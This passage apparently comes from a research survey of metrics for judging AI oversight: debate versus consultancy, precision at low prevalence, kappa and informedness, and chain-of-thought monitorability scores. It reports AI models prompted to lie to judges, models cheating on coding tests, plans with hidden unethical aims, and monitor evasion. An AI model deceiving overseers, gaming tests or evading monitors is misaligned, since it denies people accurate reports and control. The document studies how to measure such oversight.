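Knowledge of the story doesn't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants know the story too. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words by giving a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150. Michael and colleagues also gave consultants double the space. Their consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters did, 5.8% against 3.5%, but the debate judges still did better.

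Even when a debate and a consultancy contain the same number of words, they may not give the judge equally useful information. In 52% of the human consultancies where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate has an incentive to quote that evidence. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore also comes from showing judges passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out. A cleaner control would give judges both debaters' quotations without their arguments.

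### The case for letting the consultant choose

Open consultancy comes from Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which proposes training an expert to pick an answer and justify it, with a higher reward the more convincing a non-expert finds the result. After training, the expert's pick is the final answer and the non-expert has no further role. The protocol's accuracy is therefore h, which training is meant to raise.

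This could work even with an expert that wants to deceive. If the best argument for the true answer is more convincing than the best argument for the false one, an expert that lies earns less reward, so training will push it toward telling the truth.

Roger also argues that the method can beat debate when judges are erratic. To put numbers on one of Roger's examples, suppose the argument for the right answer is on average 0.2 points more convincing than the argument for the wrong one, but each argument's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A debate judge who picks the more convincing argument will be right only 56% of the time. An expert that can't foresee the random part does best by always defending the right answer, so its picks are right 100% of the time.

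The example assumes that an argument is as convincing alone as it is next to its rival. One reply to the post rejects this, because the point of debate is to let the judge compare arguments. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and might also accept a proof that it is irrational, but would have to choose between them in a debate. If lies are as convincing as the truth, a deceptive expert in open consultancy can be wrong every time, while random consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger accepts this but points out that anyone who knew they were in that situation could toss a coin and skip the consultant.

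In another reply, a researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments defends assigning the consultant's answer by coin flip. If a model is already 90% accurate, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything, which leaves little room to see whether one protocol informs the judge better than another. Starting both protocols at 50% makes any difference between them easier to detect. The researcher adds that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

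Roger responded that the right baseline depends on the purpose. Random consultancy is useful to someone developing debate who wants to know whether the second debater helps. Someone who wants the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both random consultancy and debate on the story questions if the expert is trained as described. Kenton and colleagues did not train the expert this way, so they tested a weaker version. Recchia and colleagues note that even that version is hard to beat reliably.

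### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judge accuracy itself as a metric. They give the example of an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat almost any protocol with a weak judge, although it amounts to no oversight.

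Random consultancy removes this loophole by holding h at 0.5, but they consider it too weak a baseline. Beating it shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The naive judge is no better as a baseline, because nobody knows how to adjust for the information it lacks.

They propose to measure how much an agent gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p_T is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

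ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. A positive value means the agent does better by being honest. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0 however often the agent is right, because h doesn't appear in the formula.

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the example, the judge gives the true answer 0.8 after hearing the truthful agent, but only 0.4 after hearing the liar. If accuracy counts only which answer the judge favors, the judge is right in the first run and wrong in the second, so it scores 50%. A judge that always agreed with the agent would get the same score, even though this judge believes lies less firmly than truths.

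In simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, both debaters write at the same time, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the experimenter counts as the agent. The judge's probabilities for the two sides sum to 1, so p_F = 1 − p_T. The difference becomes log p_T − log(1 − p_T), which depends only on how strongly the judge believes the truth, so it measures the judge's score. At p_T = 0.8 it is 1.39. The equality no longer holds in a debate with alternating turns, where switching sides also changes who speaks first, or in consultancy, where switching sides changes the whole conversation.

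Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant based on squared errors, and their formula for it simplifies to 2 × (p_T − p_F). This weakens their objection to earlier experiments, because the judge's average probability for the true answer in random consultancy is 0.5 + (p_T − p_F) / 2, which would rank protocols in the same order. The objection still applies to open consultancy and to the logarithmic version.

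They tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. The last column of the table converts their results with the simplified formula.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
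| Random consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate came first, but it beat a judge with no help by only three to five points, which is weak evidence with 100 questions. More surprisingly, the judge did much worse with a consultant than with no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that a judge who asks questions is easier to manipulate, because a single argument without questions did no such damage. Their instructions to the agents may also have contributed. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were true, but gave agents that wrote single arguments the milder instructions written for debaters.

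They call the experiment small and demonstrative. It relies on AI models prompted to lie, and a model with its own reasons to lie might lie better. It also averages over questions, although they point out that a single piece of bad code that gets past the judge could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Because the measure leaves out h, it can show whether a protocol rewards honesty but can't predict how often the judge's verdicts will be right.

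### Judges who start from different places

If the judges in one arm know more to begin with, the two arms' final scores will differ even if both protocols are equally good. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking each judge twice. The judges first chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or the imaging of black holes, and this answer served as each person's naive baseline. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

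Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges in the debate arm and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 other judges in the consultancy arm. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the number of judges in each arm and the number who changed their answers. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
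| Before | 41.3% ± 5.1 | 51.25% ± 5.6 | −9.9 ± 7.6 |
| After | 57.6% ± 5.2 | 48.75% ± 5.6 | 8.9 ± 7.6 |
| Change | +16.3 ± 4.9 | −2.5 ± 7.3 | 18.8 ± 8.8 |
| Distance from 50%, after | +7.6 ± 5.2 | −1.25 ± 5.6 | 8.9 ± 7.6 |

The debate group's final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, but a gap of that size could be chance. The gap also understates the effect of debate, because the debate group began almost 10 points behind.

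The change measures what the protocol did to these judges. Debate judges improved by 16.3 points, more than three standard errors, and Carro and colleagues found the gain significant after correcting for multiple tests. That gain was 18.8 points higher than the change under consultancy, a difference of just over two standard errors. But a group that starts low has more room to improve, and the first 8.7 of debate's 16.3 points only brought its judges up to chance.

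The gap between accuracy and 50% shows whether anyone should rely on the verdicts. This is unclear for these 92 judges, because their 57.6% accuracy is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that debate works or the claim that its judges did no better than chance.

One way to allow for the unequal start is to look separately at judges who began right and judges who began wrong. Of the 54 who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, and of the 38 who were right, 4 (11%) switched away from it. Under consultancy, a slightly larger share of the wrong judges switched to the right answer, 16 of 39 (41%), but 18 of the 41 who had been right (44%) switched away from it. If judges in both protocols had started at 50% accuracy and switched at these rates, accuracy would have ended at 62% for debate and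 49% for consultancy. The gap is about 14 points with a standard error of 7, so it is only just large enough to be convincing.

Two more groups read debates in the same way and gave a second answer before discussing the question with others. With them included, the accuracy of the 324 debate judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a standard error of 2.7 points on the final score. That is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, the evidence that debate beats consultancy becomes weaker. Debate's advantage in accuracy gain shrinks to 12.7 points with a standard error of 7.8, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 80 judges in the consultancy arm.

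Final scores can mislead, and this is even clearer with AI judges. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time, presumably because it knew the facts from its training. After reading the debates, its score fell to 79%. That is still 21 points higher than the score of the 92 people, so a ranking by final score would place Claude above them as a judge of debates, even though the debates helped the people and, if anything, made Claude worse.

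## Class imbalance and measures corrected for chance

Most of the debate and consultancy experiments fixed the share of right answers at one half, but nobody can fix the prevalence π, the share of bad transcripts that a monitor will meet in real use. The hypothetical monitoring team hasn't said what prevalence it expects. Its monitor flags 80% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones. The table shows how the monitor's other scores change if these two rates stay the same while π falls. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, or 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

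| Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 99% | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The monitor is equally good in every row, correctly classifying 95% of good transcripts and 80% of bad ones. Its accuracy rises a little as bad transcripts become rarer because it does better on good ones. The accuracy of never flagging anything rises much faster, and exceeds the monitor's when fewer than about 6% of transcripts are bad.

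Precision changes the most. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad and the monitor reads 100,000 of them. It catches 80 of the 100 bad ones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 1.6% of its 5,075 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% but prevalence were 2%, roughly the rate Zhang found for severe monitor evasion in real coding sessions, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

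### Precision at a stated prevalence

Researchers don't need a test set with realistic prevalence to work this out. They can measure the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f on a set with plenty of bad cases, and then calculate the precision for any prevalence:

precision at π = π × h / (π × h + (1 − π) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. The result depends on the assumption that good and bad cases are as easy to tell apart in real use as in the test.

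*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this formula to monitors that try to predict misconduct. GPT-5-mini wrote pairs of plans for the same task, one ethical and one with a hidden aim, such as steering PhD admissions toward chosen candidates. The monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts how the plan will end. Half of the plans are unethical, so the researchers restated precision at a prevalence of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests in real chatbot traffic. They acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. In their example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is applied to 100 requests. It would flag about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and 9 of the 92 harmless ones, for a precision of 44%.

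Two of the monitors show how much the false-alarm rate matters. Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical plans with a precision of 35% at 8% prevalence, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct caught 73% with a precision of 89%. These figures imply false-alarm rates of roughly 14% for Gemma and 0.8% for Qwen. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were unethical, precision would be about 0.6% for Gemma and 9% for Qwen. The researchers wanted a monitor to miss no more than 25% of unethical plans and to have a precision of at least 70% at 8% prevalence. None of the seven monitors in their main comparison met both targets.

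GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, so its precision was 100%. This doesn't guarantee high precision when misconduct is rare. A monitor with no false alarms on 1,000 good cases could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 0.3%. With GPT-5.4's hit rate of 69%, precision would then be 95% at a prevalence of 8% but only 19% at 1 in 1,000. A developer who expects misconduct to be very rare therefore needs a very large number of good cases to test a monitor's precision.

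The benchmark's main ranking uses F1, which has a high guessing floor. A monitor that flags everything has a hit rate of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on balanced pairs, so its F1 is 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it almost certainly flagged everything. GPT-4o ranks below it with an average of 0.613. In the precision analysis, however, GPT-4o raised no false alarms in four of the five areas, where it caught between 29% and 50% of the unethical plans. (The F1 scores and miss rates don't match exactly, so they may come from different runs.) GPT-4o misses many unethical plans, but its flags help distinguish them from ethical ones, which flagging everything can't do.

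### Tornado forecasts in 1884

Weather forecasters ran into the same problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored tornadoes. These are his results from March to May 1884.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
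| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, some districts reached 100% for the three months. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado", which requires no study of the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

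The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure the same year. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts and that someone who guesses makes the rest, forecasting a tornado with probability g. The hit rate is then i + (1 − i) × g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − i) × g. Subtracting one from the other leaves i:

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

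Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 54.9%, and the false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%, so informedness was 0.52. Medical researchers call this measure Youden's J. Peirce's reasoning applies the know-or-guess model behind the correction for guessing to two kinds of cases. Like that correction, it doesn't account for partial knowledge.

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected accuracy itself. If Finley had issued the same 100 tornado forecasts at random, the expected accuracy would have been

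(100/2,803) × (51/2,803) + (2,703/2,803) × (2,752/2,803) = 94.7%

The correction for guessing then gives (96.6 − 94.7) / (100 − 94.7) = 0.36, calculated from unrounded figures. In 1960, Jacob Cohen published the same formula for agreement between two raters, now known as Cohen's kappa.

| | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
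| Informedness | 0.52 | 0 |

Finley clearly had some ability to predict tornadoes, which accuracy hides. But someone who thought a false warning exactly as bad as a missed tornado would have done better to ignore the forecasts, so their value depends on how bad each kind of error is. Doolittle had little faith in the corrected figure either, because it still averaged two very different kinds of forecasts. Removing chance from such averages, Doolittle wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

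### Which guessers score zero

Researchers now use at least six measures that correct for chance in some way. In the formulas below, A is accuracy, q is the share of all cases that the overseer flags, and m is the average of q and π. Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all have the form (A − E) / (1 − E) and differ only in E, the agreement expected by chance. The formulas for alpha and AC1 assume two possible verdicts, and the alpha formula also assumes many cases.

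| Measure | Formula | Score of a guesser | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | h − f | 0 for every guesser | No |
| Balanced accuracy | (h + 1 − f) / 2 | 0.5 for every guesser | No |
| Cohen's kappa | E = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) | 0 for every guesser | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | E = m² + (1 − m)² | 0 if the guesser flags at rate π, otherwise negative | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | E = 2m(1 − m) | 0 for coin-flipping if π is 50%, but near 1 for never flagging if bad cases are rare | Yes |
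| Matthews correlation | (h − f) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))) | 0 for every guesser who uses both verdicts | Yes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of hit rate and specificity, which is informedness rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. Some monitoring studies multiply the two rates instead, so guessers who flag at different rates can get different scores. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between verdicts and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. It is zero divided by zero for an overseer who always gives the same verdict, and most software reports this as 0. Alpha also works with more than two raters and missing ratings, so it is common in studies of human annotators. In PreAct-Bench, alpha between annotators averaged 0.46.

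The next table applies all six to the hypothetical monitor from the beginning of the section. The last column gives the scores for a monitor that never flags anything.

| | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% | Never flagging, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
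| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On a balanced set, the measures give nearly the same value, except for balanced accuracy, which uses a different scale. As bad cases become rare, kappa, alpha and the Matthews correlation fall toward zero, while AC1 rises. At a prevalence of 1%, AC1 is even higher for never flagging than for a monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts. Likewise, Finley's tornado forecasts have an AC1 of 0.96, while never forecasting a tornado scores 0.98. AC1 is therefore a poor way to compare an overseer's verdicts with the truth.

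### Choosing a judge by informedness

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that informedness is the right measure for choosing an AI judge to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model misbehaves in a share x of its responses, the judge will flag a share h × x + f × (1 − x), where h is the share of misbehaving responses it flags and f is the share of acceptable responses it flags. The difference between two models' flagged shares is therefore the true difference multiplied by h − f, which is the judge's informedness. With the hypothetical monitor's informedness of 0.75, a true difference of 4 percentage points would appear as 3 points.

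Their first example comes from a safety test with 1,000 labeled responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has higher informedness (0.61 against 0.49), and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better.

That conclusion leaves out sampling noise. Judge A preserves more of a true difference between models, but its extra false alarms make its estimates noisier. For small differences at a given prevalence, the signal-to-noise ratio ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation, which is 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B, so the two are practically tied. If violations made up 1% of responses, A would need about 11% more responses than B to detect the same small difference. Informedness is the better guide when there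 are enough responses to make noise unimportant.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (an average of two F1 scores), 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulations included sampling noise, but Collot and colleagues drew hit rates and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates would be harder to separate. They also assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which fails if an AI judge favors models related to it.

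Informedness can change with the kind of bad cases, though not with their number. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight AI monitors look for errors in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Seeing the correct final answer raised the monitors' mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 83 also ended in a wrong answer, and on these the hit rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the other 24, which reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the hit rate showed no sign of improvement. If the two kinds had been equally common, the average gain in hit rate would have been roughly half as large, even at the same prevalence.

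### High agreement with low kappa

Kappa is more often used to measure agreement between two raters, neither of whom is assumed to be right. Many AI researchers distrust it because it can be close to zero when raters almost always agree. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with discovering this paradox in 1990. It occurs because the expected agreement E is very high when both raters pass nearly everything, so even excellent agreement is only slightly better than chance.

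*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. For the first attribute, the formula gives zero if one rater gave every model the same score and the other differed once. For the second, every score must have been the same, which makes kappa zero divided by zero, so the 0.00 is only a convention. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same rating 78.6% of the time on one quality scale, but kappa was −0.11.

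Those who want to replace kappa argue that prevalence shouldn't count against raters who agree. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, objected that kappa's expected agreement can approach 1 although it should never exceed 0.5. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1, and the study favors AC1 because it stays closer to the raw agreement. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) makes AC1 its main measure for similar reasons. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets were deliberately built so that one verdict dominates. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

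A low kappa can still be a useful warning. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 transcripts, and only one transcript is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, but on only one of the five that each flagged. Kappa is 0.16 and AC1 is 0.91. If the review is meant to find bad transcripts, kappa describes the result better. AC1 is high because its E, 2m(1 − m), is the probability that two random raters would disagree. As one verdict becomes nearly universal, that probability approaches zero and AC1 approaches raw agreement, so the correction disappears when it is easiest to agree by guessing the common verdict.

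Neither number can make up for a lack of rare cases. With 14 items and a single disagreement, a kappa of zero is very weak evidence of whether the raters could recognize an unusual item. Reporting the four cells of the table would be more useful, as would having the raters score more rare items where possible.

Verbal labels add to the confusion. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and one up to 0.20 is "slight". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the boundaries were arbitrary. The hypothetical monitor's kappa drops from "substantial" to "slight" as prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1 or comparing AC1 values with kappa values.

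Prevalence can also explain results that look like poor judging. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the best judge had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of 69%, well above the 50% for two equally common labels. With a chance agreement of 50%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The study attributes gaps like this to balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, which narrows the gap.

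Collot and colleagues consider all such corrections irrelevant when the truth is known, because the question is then how accurate the raters are, not how consistent they are with each other. This is a good reason to avoid kappa, alpha and AC1 for overseers, but not to stop correcting for chance, which informedness does by being zero for guessers. Prevalence should not affect a comparison of how well two overseers tell good cases from bad. Any statement about how far to trust a flag has to account for prevalence, and precision at a stated prevalence does so explicitly.

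### Debate on code and logic problems

Elasky and colleagues had to choose a measure for a set of cases that was unbalanced and differed between experiments. Their consultancy was the same as their debates except that the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks, checked by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so debate could not help merely by revealing text hidden from them.

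They measured judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score with right answers as the positive class and the F1 score with wrong answers as the positive class. They preferred it to accuracy because the share of right answers varied across model pairings and because the protocols changed how readily judges agreed with the proposer.

One of their pairings, with Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, shows why the second reason matters. When the judge saw only the proposed answer, it accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of right ones. After hearing the proposer defend the answer, it accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected only 4% of right ones. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% because most answers were right and the judge now accepted more answers. But the judge was hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Informedness rose only from 0.25 to 0.26, and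 macro-F1 stayed at 0.62.

The table shows all five pairings, with the change from consultancy to debate. The informedness values and the rates for right and wrong answers are calculated from the published error counts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Informedness | Macro-F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.78 | +14.0 points |
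| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 0.26 → 0.52 | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 0.34 → 0.62 | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | 0.51 → 0.53 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | 0.46 → 0.46 | −0.2 points |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, with gains far too large to be chance, and the results for the other two rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. Elasky and colleagues report that endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the first three, measured as a share of all verdicts, including those on right answers. Researchers usually define such an error rate as a share of wrong answers, and on that measure the fall is 23 to 28 points. Debate therefore reduced the errors that matter most in training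 by much more than the published figure.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognizing right answers and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. An AI reviewer found independent checking in 82% of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts under consultancy and 31% under debate. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

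The size of the gain also depends on how well consultancy does. For the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler instruction to the judge cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Debate's score hardly changed, but consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With the original instruction and a judge as strong as the debaters, the lead was 3.3 points. With the simpler instruction and the stronger judge together, it was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

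### The moving floor of macro-F1

Macro-F1 reduces the reward for always giving the common verdict but doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. Suppose a share r of the answers are right and a judge accepts them all. The judge's F1 for wrong answers is 0. For right answers, precision is r and the hit rate is 1, so F1 is 2r / (1 + r). The average of the two is

macro-F1 of always accepting = r / (1 + r)

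This is 0.33 if half of the answers are right, 0.43 if 74% are (as in the larger Qwen pairing), and 0.47 if 90% are. A guesser who tosses a coin scores 0.50 when half of the answers are right and 0.47 when 74% are. A guesser who accepts answers at random, but at exactly the rate r, scores 0.50 whatever r is, and no guesser can expect to do better. Informedness would be 0 for all of these guessers.

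The changing chance baseline has little effect on comparisons within a pairing, because debate and consultancy started from the same proposed answers and so had the same r (except in the last row of the table, where the consultancy run included extra problems). The gains in macro-F1 and informedness lead to the same conclusion about where debate helped.

Comparisons between pairings are less reliable. The share of right answers ranged from 61% to 74%, which raises the macro-F1 for always accepting from 0.38 to 0.43. That range is narrow enough that the five judges rank in the same order by macro-F1 as by informedness under each protocol. But the Opus pairing has the largest of the three clear gains in macro-F1 and the smallest in informedness. Both differences are well within the noise, because each logic pairing had fewer than 50 wrong answers. The results therefore don't show that debate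 helps more with logic than with code, especially since the two domains also used different models.

The distortion would be larger with a wider range of r. A hypothetical judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has an informedness of 0.60 on any mix of right and wrong answers. Its macro-F1 falls from 0.80 when half of the answers are right to 0.73 when 90% are. That drop is half the size of the gains that Elasky and colleagues found for debate.

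## The product of hit rate and specificity as a monitoring score

Precision, F1 and macro-F1 all change with the share of bad cases, which makes it hard to compare AI models that misbehave at different rates. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) uses a score that doesn't depend on that share. The paper examines monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn about a model's behavior from its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts.

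OpenAI already uses monitors that read reasoning to catch misbehavior in its own AI agents, and it plans to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor by their reasoning as they become more capable. If a monitorability score fell for an unrelated reason, people could easily mistake the fall for this expected decline.

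The score is

g-mean² = hit rate × specificity

The product of hit rate and specificity is the square of their geometric mean, or g-mean. A hypothetical monitor that flags 80% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, regardless of what share of transcripts are bad.

The blog post *CoT monitorability* (yongzx, 2026) explains why this product is better than F1. How often a model misbehaves helps us decide whether to trust it, while the monitor's hit rate and specificity show whether we could detect misbehavior. F1 depends on both, so a model that misbehaved less often would appear harder to monitor, even at the same hit rate and specificity.

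The F1 of a monitor that flags everything rises with prevalence, to above 0.999 if 99.9% of transcripts are bad. Its g-mean² is always 0 because it never passes a good transcript. A monitor that flags nothing also has a g-mean² of 0 because its hit rate is 0.

### Three kinds of test

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, summarize the three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues use.

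- An outcome-property test looks for behavior that the experimenter can identify from the model's output, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to detect it from the reasoning.
- A process test uses problems with known routes to the answer. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find evidence of a valid route in the reasoning.
- An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer.

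Outcome-property tests are the closest to real monitoring, and the plain product suits them well if the labels are right. Researchers who had worked with the released tests showed in an August 2026 critique that some labels are doubtful. The coding tasks are meant to be impossible without cheating, so the test labels every pass as cheating. The experimenters make a task "impossible" by, for example, demanding a program many times shorter than a reference solution. In one case the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but a model wrote an honest solution in 93. When the critics counted only cheating for which the model had no good excuse, the monitor's score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 points.

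Process tests have a different weakness. They have no clear negative cases, because a model that gave a wrong answer may still have tried a valid route and made a mistake. The critics conclude that these tests can measure only a hit rate, and a monitor that always claimed to see a valid route would get a perfect one.

### The floor of the plain product

A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero, but other guessers don't. If a guesser flags a share q of transcripts without reading them, its hit rate is q and its specificity is 1 − q, so it scores

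q(1 − q)

The product of hit rate and specificity is 0.09 for a guesser that flags one transcript in ten at random, and it peaks at 0.25 for one that flags half. A coin flip therefore scores the same as a monitor that catches a quarter of bad transcripts and never flags a good one. That monitor would be useful, since every transcript it flags is bad, while the coin's flags carry no information. Informedness, which is hit rate minus false-alarm rate, gives the coin 0 and the monitor 0.25.

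A little algebra shows how the two measures are related. If J is informedness, then

g-mean² = ((1 + J)² − (hit rate − specificity)²) / 4

So g-mean² increases with informedness, but a gap between hit rate and specificity lowers it. The coin has no gap, because both of its rates are 50%. The cautious monitor has rates of 25% and 100%, and this gap lowers its score to the same value as the coin's.

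It also follows that a monitor with a g-mean² of P must have an informedness between 2√P − 1 and P.

| g-mean² | Lowest possible informedness | Highest possible informedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product of hit rate and specificity (g-mean²) is hard to interpret only when it is low. Apart from sampling error, any score above 0.25 guarantees that a monitor is better than guessing. Above about 0.7, the product is nearly equal to informedness, so it hardly matters which one a researcher reports.

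### Crediting only what the hint caused

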